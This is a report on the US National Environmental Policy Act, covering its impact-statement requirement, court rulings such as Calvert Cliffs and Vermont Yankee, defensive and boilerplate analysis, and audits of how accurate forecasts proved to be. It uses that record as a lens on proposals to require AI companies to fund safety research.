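# Environmental Impact Statements, Defensive Analysis and the Case of Required AI Safety Research

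## What an environmental impact statement is, and what would count as boilerplate

An environmental impact statement is a written study of what a proposed government action would do to the environment. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to produce one before any major action with significant environmental effects, such as building a dam or paying for a highway. The agency proposing the action is responsible for both the study and the decision. More than half a century of practice under NEPA therefore bears on whether organisations, in any field, learn anything when the law orders them to analyse their own plans.

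Lawmakers now face that question over artificial intelligence, because some of them want to require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models to do or fund research on making those models safe. Such a requirement could produce new findings, or it could produce reports that companies write to be defensible. NEPA's long record shows how a similar requirement turned out.

### What the Act requires

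The requirement entered the bill late. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* recounts that the Senate bill of early 1969 mainly authorised research and set up an advisory council. Lynton Caldwell, testifying at a hearing that April, urged Senator Henry Jackson to give the policy an "action-forcing" part, for instance by making agencies evaluate the environmental effects of their own proposals. Jackson agreed that without some such procedure "these lofty declarations are nothing more than that". His amended bill called for a "finding" by the responsible official that the agency had studied the environmental impact. The committee that reconciled the House and Senate versions replaced "finding" with "detailed statement", which gives other people more to read and object to than a finding that an official can sign in one line.

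Section 102(2)(C) of the Act holds the duty. It applies to proposals for legislation and to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". In the original wording, which Deutsch (1975), in *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years*, reprinted, the responsible official had to cover five topics:

- the environmental impact of the proposed action;
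- any harmful effects that the agency could not avoid if it went ahead;
- alternatives to the action;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of resources.

The alternatives have the closest link to the decision, since they compare the road the agency wants with a different road or no road. Congress rewrote parts of the list in June 2023. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Cooperation of agencies; reports; availability of information; recommendations*, limits the study to "reasonably foreseeable" effects and a reasonable range of technically and economically feasible alternatives. It also requires agencies to use reliable data and ensure the scientific integrity of the analysis. Section 102 does not require agencies to compare the forecasts with events after construction. Such a follow-up audit takes place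 only if an agency or an outside researcher has another reason to do one.

Few federal actions reach a full statement. NEPA applies to more than 100,000 actions a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), and agencies sort them into three levels of review. A former official who had overseen NEPA at the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that supervises how agencies apply the Act, described the levels in testimony at the House Committee on Natural Resources hearing *The Weaponization of the National Environmental Policy Act* (2018).

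The lightest level of review is the categorical exclusion. An agency or Congress decides in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant effect, and a project in that class, such as resurfacing an existing road, needs no study unless it is unusual in some way. If no exclusion applies and the agency does not know whether the effects would be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study to answer that question. The assessment ends either in a "finding of no significant impact" or in a decision to write the full environmental impact statement. An agency can also reach the finding by adding measures that reduce the expected harm below the level considered significant.

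Agencies prepare impact statements for only a small share of projects. According to the same testimony, they covered more than 275,000 activities funded under the economic stimulus law of 2009 with about 184,000 categorical exclusions, about 7,000 environmental assessments and fewer than 900 impact statements. The Federal Highway Administration reported in 2007 that about 92 per cent of highway projects went through on exclusions, with the rest split evenly between assessments and statements. Evidence about impact statements therefore covers only the projects with the largest expected effects.

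### One road, from notice to decision

Suppose a state highway department wants to build an eleven-mile bypass to take lorries off a town's main street. The cheapest route runs north of the town, across a river and forty acres of wetland. NEPA binds federal agencies, not states, but the department wants federal money, and granting it is a federal action. In such cases the Act lets a state agency prepare the environmental impact statement for its own project, provided a federal official guides the work, takes part in it and independently evaluates the result.

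According to a memo of the House Committee on Natural Resources (2024), the process usually begins with a notice of intent, in which the agency publicly announces that it will prepare a statement on the bypass. The agency then begins scoping, asking other public bodies and local people which issues deserve detailed study and which it can pass over quickly. For example, the fire chief asks about response times during construction, and an angling club asks about silt on the gravel where trout spawn.

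The agency and its consultants then write a draft. It compares the northern route with a longer southern route through farmland, widening the main street, and building nothing. For each option, it estimates traffic, noise, runoff and loss of wetland. The agency publishes the draft and takes comments for at least 45 days. Federal agencies with relevant expertise must comment, and a separate law from December 1970 requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review and comment on every impact statement. The anglers might send in ten years of their own fish counts.

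NEPA, as passed in 1970, required agencies to consult one another and make the statement public, but it did not provide for a draft. CEQ added the draft in its early guidelines. The April 1971 version, as Deutsch described it, also required agencies to discuss in the statement the problems and objections that commenters had raised. In the example, the agency must now say in the final statement what it makes of the fish counts. It publishes that document, waits 30 days and issues a record of decision explaining what it has decided and why. It may keep the northern route but lengthen the bridge to spare the gravel, or it may keep the route and change nothing.

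Either choice is lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that NEPA requires an agency to take a "hard look" at environmental consequences, but not to rank them above other concerns. An agency that has adequately identified the damage to the wetland may still conclude that a quieter main street justifies that damage. The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a bill to amend NEPA, included a clause to write this principle into the statute, under which nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome".

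### Who could object, and what a court could do

Congress gave no agency the power to enforce the duty. CEQ could issue guidance and, from 1978, regulations, but it could not make another agency obey them. NEPA also had no clause on lawsuits over the quality of a review until December 2026. People who thought a statement inadequate went to court anyway, almost immediately, and judges began enforcing the duty. The challengers sued under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute under which courts review federal agencies' decisions. Bookbinder (2026) explained in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo opposing the bill, that the APA let anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action sue, normally within six years.

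How much an agency has to fear from a successful challenge depends on the remedy. If a judge finds the bypass statement defective because it never seriously examined the southern route, the court can vacate the approval, remand the analysis, or do both. Vacatur cancels the approval, leaving the department with no lawful federal decision to build on until the agency makes a new one. Remand sends the flawed analysis back to the agency for correction. If the court remands without vacatur, the approval stays in force and construction may continue during the correction. Hite (2025), in *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, noted that courts have treated vacatur as the "ordinary" remedy under the Administrative Procedure Act. They typically used it where an agency had skipped the review altogether, or where the error cast "serious doubt" on the decision. Injunctions,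 which order a party to stop work or take some action, were less common because a judge first had to weigh the harm, the balance between the parties and the public interest.

That description held until 3 December 2026, when the President signed an Act that gives NEPA lawsuits their own rules, as the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) confirms. Challengers now have 150 days to sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), and a court that finds a review flawed can only send it back to the agency while the project continues. Almost all the evidence on how agencies write impact statements comes from before this change, when an agency could lose its project over a bad statement.

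### Boilerplate, defensive analysis and discovery

In this report, boilerplate means text that meets a requirement but could be moved to another case with little change and would not alter any decision. An example is "Construction may cause temporary increases in noise, and contractors will follow applicable regulations." This is true of the bypass and every other road project, and no official would use it to choose between the northern and southern routes.

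Defensive analysis is analysis whose content was chosen to survive a challenge rather than to inform a decision. It need not be boilerplate. Suppose the consultants on the bypass remember that another state lost a case because its statement overlooked bats. They commission a bat survey and write forty careful pages on it, though no biologist expects bats on any of the four options. The chapter is original, accurate and specific to the site, but they included it to satisfy a judge. Boilerplate can come from habit or a tight budget, even when no one expects a lawsuit.

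Discovery means finding out something relevant that the decision-maker did not know and might not have wished to know. (In litigation, the word refers to the exchange of evidence before a trial.) For example, test drilling for the statement might show that the groundwater beneath the northern route feeds the town's wells. The decision-maker's possible reluctance matters because an organisation studying its own plan would look for facts in the plan's favour even without a statute. A legal duty is therefore useful mainly for uncovering facts that the organisation had reason to avoid.

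An agency that studies a problem because it fears a lawsuit can still discover something. The department may have ordered the drilling only because its lawyers insisted, but the wells are still there. So the motive behind a chapter does not determine its value. Outsiders can rarely establish the motive, but they can look at the documents and at what happened to the projects.

### Four signs of drift

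If required studies have drifted from informing choices towards defending them, four kinds of evidence should show it, though each also has an innocent explanation.

**One sign of boilerplate is length out of proportion to the issues.** A statement written to inform should give many pages to the issues that make the choice difficult, such as the wetland and the wells, and few to bats. A writer who fears being accused of leaving something out will cover everything at similar depth, because a judge may ask about any of it.

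**Text reused across cases.** A researcher can compare the bypass statement with the last ten from the same office and measure how much of the wording recurs. Some reuse is sensible, since facts about trout biology apply in more than one county. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, the amendment behind the December 2026 Act expressly lets agencies draw on analysis from "a different but similar project". Reuse suggests boilerplate when it appears in passages that should be specific to the location, especially the forecasts and the comparison of alternatives.

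**Some forecasts are too vague to be checked.** "Noise levels could rise at some homes" will never turn out false. A forecast that "noise at the twelve houses on Mill Lane will rise by nine decibels within five years" can be checked, which makes it useful to the residents and to whoever plans the next bypass. An author worried about litigation has reason to prefer the vague version, and so does an honest author who doesn't know how much the noise will rise. But the honest author can usually give a range or say which measurement would settle the question.

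**Decisions that do not change** can be a sign of boilerplate. If the project in the record of decision almost always matches the one in the notice of intent, the study in between probably informed nobody who could act on it. But this sign can mislead badly. Engineers who know that a statement is coming may move a road out of a wetland before they publish anything, and the documents will then show a plan that never changed. A good plan will also come through an honest study unchanged.

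Length is by far the easiest of these to measure, but it proves little by itself, partly because of how agencies use NEPA. Most treat it as what the Congressional Research Service calls an "umbrella" for coordinating the studies and consultations that other laws require. The bypass might need a Clean Water Act permit to fill the wetland and a consultation under the Endangered Species Act, and the paperwork for both can end up in the impact statement. If NEPA were repealed, the agency would in principle still owe those studies under the other statutes. Comments also add length. An agency that prints several hundred letters and replies to each produces a longer statement than one that received none, and it may have learned more.

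Longer statements also tend to concern more controversial projects, so a statement may be long because the case is hard. A short statement can still be boilerplate. Thirty pages on the bypass could consist entirely of sentences that would fit any road, while a thousand-page report might include drilling results that change the route. Page counts are informative only alongside some measure of what the pages are about, such as how many deal with issues that separate one alternative from another.

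## 1970 to 1980: courts enforce the statement and agencies write for judges

### What the designers expected

Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University who advised Senator Jackson's committee, wanted more "action-forcing" measures than the self-evaluation that Congress adopted. The Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*, a history of the Act, reprints his testimony. He also wanted licensing bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission to include environmental requirements in their procedures, and the Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, to scrutinise agencies' plans, especially for public works. The Act as passed did not mention the budget office, which could have cut off the money for a bad project.

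The committee's staff had a fairly exact theory of how the statement would change decisions. Daniel Dreyfus, who drafted section 102 with William Van Ness, later explained it with the political scientist Helen Ingram in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1976). They wrote that agencies always have more proposals than they can carry out, so officials drop some at every stage. A proposal that came with "an environmental horror story" would start at a disadvantage, because an administrator with a choice would rather back another project than defend that one before superiors, rival agencies and the public. On this theory, the statement affects decisions inside the agency before anyone has sued.

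The drafters knew that officials would want to play down the harm from their favourite projects, so they relied on two checks. One was comment from other agencies, which in water policy were often rivals and often well informed. The other was the threat of litigation, which the drafters intended as an incentive for agencies to "make a fair appraisal". They therefore planned for agencies to write with a judge in mind, and hoped that judges would reward candour.

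The drafters did not plan for long impact statements. They modeled the statement on a 90-day review of federal water projects, in which an agency had already justified a dam economically and described the alternatives elsewhere. The statement only had to add the environmental effects, and Congress provided no money for anything larger.

Senator Edmund Muskie, who led the Senate's work on pollution, did not trust agencies to police themselves and thought outsiders would struggle to challenge Jackson's "finding". His compromise with Jackson replaced the finding and added duties to consult other agencies and to publish. Muskie told the Senate that environmental agencies would determine "the nature and extent of environmental impact". The Federal Highway Administration notes that this was a misunderstanding, since the agency that wanted the project still wrote the study. Publicity and lawsuits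 therefore had to provide the check that an independent author might have provided. Few legislators noticed, because the floor debates were mostly about CEQ.

### Calvert Cliffs

In 1970 Baltimore Gas and Electric was building a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, on the Maryland shore of Chesapeake Bay. Local opponents and national environmental groups went to court over the rules by which the Atomic Energy Commission meant to apply NEPA to reactor licences generally. The Commission had taken most of that year to write them, and they kept environmental questions at a distance:

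- The Commission's staff would assemble environmental papers for each plant, but the board that heard the application had to consider effects other than radiation only if a party raised them.
- Nobody could raise such effects at all in a hearing that the Commission had announced before 4 March 1971, fourteen months after NEPA took effect.
- If another agency certified that the plant met its standards, for instance on water quality, the board had to accept the certificate and could not weigh the harm for itself.
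- Where a plant had received its construction permit before 1970, the Commission would put off any environmental review until the operating licence, when the concrete had set.

The D.C. Circuit rejected all four rules in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), decided on 23 July. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts can make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. The Commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and settle only the disputes the parties brought; it had to consider environmental values itself at every distinct stage of the process. Wright called the Commission's reliance on other agencies' certificates a "total abdication of responsibility". A water agency can certify that a plant's discharge meets the limit, but it has no reason to ask whether the electricity justifies the remaining damage, a comparison that only the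 licensing body makes.

NEPA tells agencies to comply "to the fullest extent possible". House negotiators had pressed for the phrase as a qualification, but Wright read it as a strict standard. An agency could cite a clear conflict with another statute as a reason not to comply, but not inconvenience, delay or expense. Wright also wrote that if an agency had weighed the environment against other goals, a court would probably overturn the result only if the balance was arbitrary or plainly gave the environment too little weight. If the agency had not done the weighing fully and in good faith, the court had to reverse.

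This gave private challengers something they could prove. They could show that the file contained nothing on how warm water affects fish eggs just by reading it. Persuading a judge that a reactor does more harm than good would have taken rival experts and a great deal of time, and the judge might still have deferred to the agency.

The Commission did not appeal. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) reported that the Commission, which until recently had studied only radiation, now had to determine a broad range of "conventional" environmental effects for each plant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) read the ruling as notice to every other federal agency. New environmental law firms, funded by the Ford Foundation and other donors, were ready to use it. They could afford to fight over projects of only local interest, which the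 Act's drafters had not foreseen. Deutsch put the number of NEPA cases in the first five years at almost 500.

### From eight pages to nine volumes

Early in 1970 the Interior Department had to decide on a land-use permit for a road from the Yukon River to Alaska's North Slope, where oil companies had found the largest oil field in North America. The road would be used to build an 800-mile pipeline to the port of Valdez. According to Dreyfus and Ingram, the impact statement for the road filled eight typewritten pages, including the discussion of alternatives. The Army Corps of Engineers had covered its dredging programmes in the Great Lakes in three pages.

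Native villages and environmental organisations sued, and a federal court halted the work. In January 1971 the Department issued a draft statement on the pipeline itself. The draft concluded, Time reported, that strict regulation could "reduce foreseeable environmental costs to acceptable levels". At hearings the next month Representative John Dingell, who had sponsored the House version of NEPA, said the draft did not comply with the Act. The draft was thin partly because Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium, had not yet presented specific designs for the whole line and planned to submit them piece by piece during construction, according to an *Engineering News-Record* article reprinted in *Alaskan Oil* (Siehl, 1973).

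The final statement came out in March 1972. The Department of the Interior (1972) warned journalists in its announcement that the nine volumes weighed at least 25 pounds a set. The paperback edition cost about 40 dollars. The second volume of the Department of the Interior's *Final environmental impact statement proposed trans-Alaska pipeline* (1972) alone has about 555 pages, counting its front matter and appendix, which makes it nearly seventy times as long as the eight-page road statement. The comparison makes the road statement look a little worse than it was, because that statement covered a permit for a road, while the nine volumes covered the pipeline, the port and the tanker route to California.

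The titles of the Department of the Interior's six main volumes show what each covered. One introduced and summarised the rest. Two described the existing environment along the pipeline and the sea route. One evaluated the impacts, one dealt with alternatives, and the last recorded consultations and answered points raised in review and at the hearings. Three more volumes analysed economics and national security.

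Much of this was real analysis. The impact study estimated that the oil pipeline would need about 83 million cubic yards of gravel and other material. It also estimated that tanker accidents might, in the worst case, spill an average of 140,000 barrels of oil a year, and it identified the salmon of Prince William Sound as especially vulnerable. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there and spilled roughly 260,000 barrels. The chapters on alternatives covered other ports, icebreaking tankers, railways and several routes across Canada. They also discussed geothermal power, oil shale and the use of nuclear explosions to free natural gas, none of which the Secretary of the Interior could have chosen in place of a pipeline permit.

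Yet the nine volumes did not examine in detail whether oil and natural gas should share a single corridor, which turned out to be one of the main environmental questions. Alaska's gas would need a pipeline too, probably through Canada, and if the oil went the same way, no tankers would be necessary. The importance of this question became clear partly from documents that the government released after the final statement, because of the lawsuit.

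The largest engineering correction had come earlier. In mid-1970 the companies thought that only a tenth of the pipeline needed to be above ground. Government scientists feared that hot oil in a buried pipe would thaw the frozen soil until the ground sank and the pipe broke, and some of them wanted up to nine-tenths of it raised. The January 1971 draft, which Dingell found unlawful, already called for burying only 52 per cent. The statement's later growth from draft to final version therefore did not contribute to the change. NEPA may not deserve all the credit either, since the government controlled the right-of-way and could have insisted on the change anyway. The Secretary approved the pipeline in May 1972. In November 1973 Congress passed a law that barred further NEPA challenges to it, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether the nine-volume statement was adequate.

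Other statements were getting longer too. At a U.S. Supreme Court argument in April 1976 about coal mining on the Great Plains, a lawyer brought the six-volume statement for the Eastern Powder River Basin to show the justices what one looked like, and told them he couldn't lift it.

### The critics and their opponents

Joseph Sax, a law professor who had done much to open the courts to environmental suits, gave up on the impact statement procedure early. In *The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA* (1973), he wrote that faith in the redeeming power of procedural reform was "nine parts myth and one part coconut oil". He argued that experts on an agency's payroll will not conclude against their employer, that agencies stand by their subordinates and traditional friends, and that the policy that counts is the one the legislature funds, whatever it declares in preambles. He expected that requiring such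 agencies to explain themselves would produce little more than explanations and work for environmental consultants.

Dreyfus and Ingram, one of whom had helped write the law, argued instead that impact statements had become "too long, disjointed and complex" because courts and CEQ had loaded them with work the drafters never intended. Many agencies had no formal document giving the reasons for a decision. Environmentalists had tried for years to get those reasons in writing, and the courts wanted them too, so agencies put their whole case in the impact statement. CEQ's 1971 guidelines required statements "complete enough to stand on their own". Courts and CEQ also applied the Act to projects already under way, which left agencies with a huge backlog of statements on decisions they could no longer practicably change. Their best people spent the first years justifying old commitments. Agencies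 therefore produced defensive analysis in this period both because they feared judges and because there was often no decision left to inform.

Eugene Bardach and Lucian Pugliaresi blamed litigation in *The Environmental-Impact Statement vs. the Real World* (1977). They argued that an official who expects a challenge has every reason to include each conceivable effect and very little reason to say which ones matter. Admitting doubt in a public document is also dangerous, because the other side's lawyers can use it. Dingell had come to a similar view of his own law. *NEPA* (Gray, 1979) cites his worry that the country was "breeding a race of environmental impact writers" who set out certain facts in certain forms, regardless of the real facts.

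CEQ was more optimistic. Its March 1976 review of six years' experience at seventy agencies found that most large ones had set up special high-level offices for NEPA work. CEQ wanted these offices fully staffed so that agency leaders could use the analyses as "an effective management tool", and it recommended more training for the people who prepared statements. Gray expected the same offices, and the expensive consultants who often did the writing, to make statements procedurally acceptable and immune to the usual lines of attack. Both views are plausible, because a specialist office can bring biologists into planning early, but it can also isolate them from the engineers, who then never read their documents.

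Some of the Act's defenders conceded much of this. Andrews (1976), in *NEPA in Practice*, judged it weak as a policy mandate but "extraordinarily effective" as administrative reform. Miller, Anderson and Liroff (1976), in *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policy Making*, called it "neither paper tiger nor straitjacket" and thought Congress had aimed at the early, high-level choices that shape policy, not just the design of particular construction projects. The political scientists Paul Friesema and Paul Culhane went further. According to Dreyfus and Ingram, they held that a statement's scientific quality had no bearing on its power to change things, but that a clear, detailed and forceful comment from outside could move an agency.

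If Friesema and Culhane were right, a badly written statement might still be useful, because outsiders could learn about a plan from it in time to object. Most of the critics judged the documents as analysis, while the defenders asked whose views agencies now had to hear. Neither side had much systematic evidence. They relied on insiders' memories, surveys of the existing literature and studies of a few agencies, and scholars writing in the same 1976 journal issue disagreed about whether the agencies had embraced the Act or were stalling.

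### CEQ's cure of 1978

In May 1977, President Jimmy Carter took up the complaint that impact statements were too long. He said he did not want them "measured by the inch or weighed by the pound", and he ordered CEQ to replace its advisory guidelines with regulations. CEQ issued the regulations in November 1978 and addressed the critics' complaint, writing that NEPA's purpose was to foster excellent action and not to generate paperwork, "even excellent paperwork".

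The remedy began with scoping, an early round of consultation meant to remove topics as much as to collect them. Agencies could dismiss an insignificant issue with a short explanation. The regulations called the comparison of alternatives the "heart" of the statement. They required agencies to examine all reasonable alternatives rigorously, including doing nothing, and to present the effects of each so that readers could compare them. Statements had to be "analytic rather than encyclopedic", discussing each impact in proportion to its importance. They also had to assess proposals rather than justify decisions already made, which addressed the complaint about the backlog.

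Under the page limits, the text of a final statement should normally be less than 150 pages, or less than 300 for a proposal of unusual scope or complexity. The limits covered the core chapters, from the purpose of the project to its environmental consequences, but not the appendices, so a writer could comply by moving material to the back. The word "normally" also allowed exceptions, and many later statements ran far past both figures.

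The regulations also created the record of decision, in which an agency had to name the alternative it considered environmentally preferable, even when it chose a different one. Officials could not do this with boilerplate, and it was an uncomfortable statement to sign. The rules on follow-up were much weaker. CEQ wrote that agencies "may" monitor what happened after approval and should do so in important cases, but they had no general duty to check their forecasts.

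CEQ also tried to reduce the legal risk of writing shorter statements. It said it intended that trivial violations of the regulations should not give anyone grounds to sue. But judges decided the lawsuits, and they had spent eight years asking whether agencies had left anything out. An agency lawyer advising in 1979 on whether to drop a chapter had to guess how a judge would view the omission.

### The Supreme Court confines judges to procedure

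In *Calvert Cliffs*, Wright had left courts limited room to overturn an agency's decision on its merits. Some appeals courts seemed ready to go further. In 1972 the Eighth Circuit, hearing a case about the Gillham Dam in Arkansas, said that courts had to review agencies' substantive decisions under NEPA, but it let the dam go ahead. As late as 1979, Gray reported that no court had stopped a project because the agency's decision was wrong in light of its impact statement.

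The Supreme Court sharply limited what courts could demand of agencies in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided in April 1978. The case combined disputes over two nuclear plants. In the first, the D.C. Circuit had struck down a rule on the environmental effects of nuclear waste because it thought the Commission's hearings had not tested the evidence properly. In the second, over a plant in Michigan, it had sent back a construction permit, partly because the Commission had not examined energy conservation as an alternative to the plant. The justices reversed both rulings without dissent. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges may not impose procedures beyond those that statutes require, and that NEPA's mandate to agencies is "essentially procedural". He also wrote that a statement is not inadequate just because the agency did not consider every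 imaginable alternative. Opponents who want an agency to study something have to explain it clearly enough to be of use, and the Michigan group had mentioned conservation only vaguely.

*Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* completed the narrowing of judicial review under NEPA in January 1980. The federal housing department had approved low-income housing on a site on Manhattan's Upper West Side. Neighbours objected that it would concentrate poor residents in one area. The department looked at other sites, found that moving would delay the housing by two years or more, and kept its plan. An appeals court ruled that delay could not outweigh the environmental objection. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, with only Justice Thurgood Marshall dissenting. Under NEPA, a court can check only that an agency has considered the environmental consequences, and cannot tell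 it how much weight to give them.

This restraint is reasonable, because judges have no mandate to choose between housing and crowding, and Congress had not given them a rule for doing so. But it means that an agency may lose in court for overlooking a topic even if its decision was sensible, while an agency that describes serious harm and goes ahead anyway is safe. A legally adequate statement also does not guarantee a sound project. The Ninth Circuit upheld the impact statement for Idaho's Teton Dam in 1974, and the dam collapsed in June 1976 as its reservoir was filling for the first time.

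*Vermont Yankee* did give agencies some relief, since a court would now be less patient with an opponent who had kept quiet until the lawsuit. Together with scoping, that should have made it safer to leave out a topic nobody had raised. But agencies had no such protection when they left out a topic someone had raised, however marginal, and a single letter was enough to raise one.

### Why the marginal chapter gets written

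The incentive is easiest to see in numbers. These are invented. Suppose the consultants on the bypass are wondering whether to write the chapter on bats. The survey and the text would cost 40,000 dollars. The chance that anyone sues over the statement is 20 per cent. If someone does, the chance that the missing chapter loses the case is 5 per cent, and the resulting delay would cost 10 million dollars. The expected loss from leaving the chapter out is then

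0.20 × 0.05 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 dollars.

The agency saves 60,000 dollars on average by paying for the chapter, even if everyone involved knows that bats cannot affect the choice of route. It would break even if the combined probability of being sued and losing because of the omission were 0.4 per cent. With a one-in-five chance of a suit, the agency would need to lose only one suit in fifty over the omission to justify the expense. A manager who was neither timid nor cynical, but careful with public money, would also pay for the chapter.

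The calculation also suggests why statements became encyclopaedic rather than just somewhat padded. Suppose there are thirty marginal topics like the bats, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a suit if omitted. If the statement omits all thirty, a challenger will win about 79 per cent of the time, and adding one chapter barely helps. If it already covers twenty-nine, adding the last is worth the full 100,000 dollars. Covering all thirty costs 1.2 million dollars and avoids an expected loss of about 1.6 million. Each chapter an agency adds makes the next one more worth adding, so stopping halfway is poor value.

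CEQ's page limits barely change this calculation, because an agency that exceeded them faced no penalty. Scoping can lower the 5 per cent, and a law that lets construction continue while the agency corrects its analysis, as the Act of December 2026 does, can lower the 10 million.

The calculation is the same for the bats as for the groundwater that feeds the town's wells, and it leads the agency to choose the cheapest text a judge will accept. If a $40,000 summary of published studies protects the approval as well as $400,000 of fieldwork, the agency will buy the summary.

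In this calculation, pages that nobody reads do not raise the agency's expected loss. Wrong forecasts do not raise it either, because a court reviews a statement on what the agency knew when it decided. The residents of Mill Lane could hear ten decibels more noise than predicted without any change in the agency's expected loss.

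## 1976 to 2002: were the forecasts accurate, and did they change decisions?

In the first decade of NEPA, 75 federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements, according to a paper by the political scientist Paul Culhane in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). Few people went back to check whether the forecasts had come true, partly because the effects of a dam or highway can take years to appear. A follow-up audit can establish whether a forecast was accurate. Whether the statement changed anyone's decision is a separate question, since officials can ignore an accurate forecast or move a road because of an inaccurate one.

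Scholars disagreed about how much the forecasts' accuracy mattered. Some thought NEPA improved decisions by making them more scientific. Others credited the environmentally minded staff who had joined the agencies because of the law, or the outsiders who could now see an agency's plans and object. Culhane pointed out that only the scientific account depends on the forecasts being correct.

### Twenty-nine statements, 1,105 forecasts

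Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher tested that account in their book *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987). They drew 150 statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 for fieldwork, aiming for about six each on water projects, public lands, highways, buildings and energy. They preferred statements written from 1975 onwards, when most agencies had got used to the procedure, and projects finished early enough to leave five years of results. To save on travel, they chose projects in ten geographical clusters. The 29 are therefore varied but not a random sample, and they offer little evidence about proposals that agencies dropped.

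The researchers found 1,105 forecasts, counting any passage in a final statement about the future consequences of the proposed action. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, another 11 per cent predicted no effect, and almost two-thirds described effects only in words. Only one gave a numerical probability. When the writers said how significant an effect would be, they called it insignificant about seven times as often as significant.

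The team then looked for evidence on 239 of the forecasts, using agencies' records and 120 interviews. They found usable figures for just over half. For the rest, they relied on simple facts, such as whether an agency had carried out a promised measure, or on documents and accounts from people who knew the project. Only nine biological forecasts had figures, although harm to wildlife was one of the things Congress most wanted agencies to foresee. Culhane wrote that the teams found no adequate information on 29 per cent of the forecasts. His results still include ratings for all 239, so some ratings must rest on thin evidence.

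| How the outcome compared with the forecast | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but arguably right | 69 | 29% |
| Not contradicted, mostly because the wording was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Partly wrong, disputed or unclear | 65 | 27% |
| Wrong, or harm that the writers missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

Only 29 per cent of the forecasts were right, but only 8 per cent were plainly wrong, so critics and defenders of NEPA can both cite the results. Culhane described the forecasts as "not inaccurate".

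### A forecast that could not fail

In 1977 the federal housing department wrote a statement on Shepard Park, a group of apartment blocks planned for St. Paul, Minnesota. It predicted that the city's school system "has sufficient capacity to handle additional students from the Shepard Park Development". Enrolment at the local school had fallen from almost 600 in 1970 to about 300, so the forecast would have held whether the new flats sent no children there or 300. Culhane's team could find every enrolment figure they wanted but could not think of a likely result that would have proved the department wrong. They rated the forecast "within range of a vague forecast", as they did 63 others.

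It would have been easy to write a checkable forecast, such as "Shepard Park will add no more than 40 pupils by 1982". But Culhane thought the original was sensible. The flats were for well-off tenants and pensioners, and the school was half empty. As with some other vague forecasts, nobody needed a more precise one, because no decision depended on the exact number of children.

The same department was more definite about Newington Forest, a housing estate in Virginia close to a firing range used by the Washington police and prison services, writing that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, several dozen stray bullets fired by a military police unit hit the estate's houses and gardens.

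In Boston's harbour the Army Corps of Engineers got a safety forecast right and the main economic one wrong. The Corps had promised to keep the vibration from underwater blasting below a strict limit at the nearest building, and it did. The strongest blast caused about as much vibration as a small child jumping on a carpeted floor, which the Corps's contractor measured for comparison. But the Corps had justified the whole project by predicting that a deeper channel would bring in deeper tankers. The number of these tankers fell because the power station that received most of them closed at about the time the work ended.

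Forecasts on controversial subjects were the least accurate. The researchers scored accuracy from 1 to 4, and the average was 2.80 overall but 2.29 for controversial effects. No controversial forecast was rated "close". This counts against the idea that opposition sharpens analysis, although people also tend to quarrel over effects that are hard to predict.

Interviews turned up only three effects that the writers had failed to anticipate and another five that they had badly understated. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of those five in its comments, but the Corps had flatly denied it. The low total is encouraging, but it includes only effects that somebody noticed. The one harmful surprise, poisons stirred up by dredging in Tacoma harbour, was discovered only because later studies showed that the sediment was toxic.

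### Britain and Australia

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions that developers had made for 28 British projects. They could check only 488 (56 per cent), because of missing data, vague wording and questions of timing. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate, which is 79 per cent of the predictions they could check but only 44 per cent of all 865. Like the Americans, they found very few surprises (six).

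Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements was less encouraging. He scored only predictions that were important, numerical and testable. A prediction scored 100 per cent if it matched the measured effect and 50 per cent if either was double the other. The average score was 44 per cent overall and 33 per cent for predictions that had understated the harm.

These results cannot be used to rank the three countries, because the auditors measured accuracy differently. They suggest that forecasts appear more accurate when they are harder to check. *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Dipper, 1998), an early report on eight British projects, found that 78 per cent of the predictions were qualitative. Buckley had excluded qualitative predictions, which are easier to judge correct.

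Peter Duinker, another contributor to the Environment Canada volume, titled his paper "Better Quantitative and Wrong than Qualitative and Untestable!" The argument for this view is that a forecaster can learn from a wrong number and do better on the next dam. Culhane replied that Congress had not made agencies write thousands of statements "so that number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". He said it had wanted officials to think about consequences and to let other people see their plans. Culhane's argument is the stronger one for Shepard Park. But he also conceded that agencies cannot improve their forecasts if they do not know what their projects did. Duinker's argument is hard to answer for fish or groundwater, where the next agency needs to know how much harm to expect.

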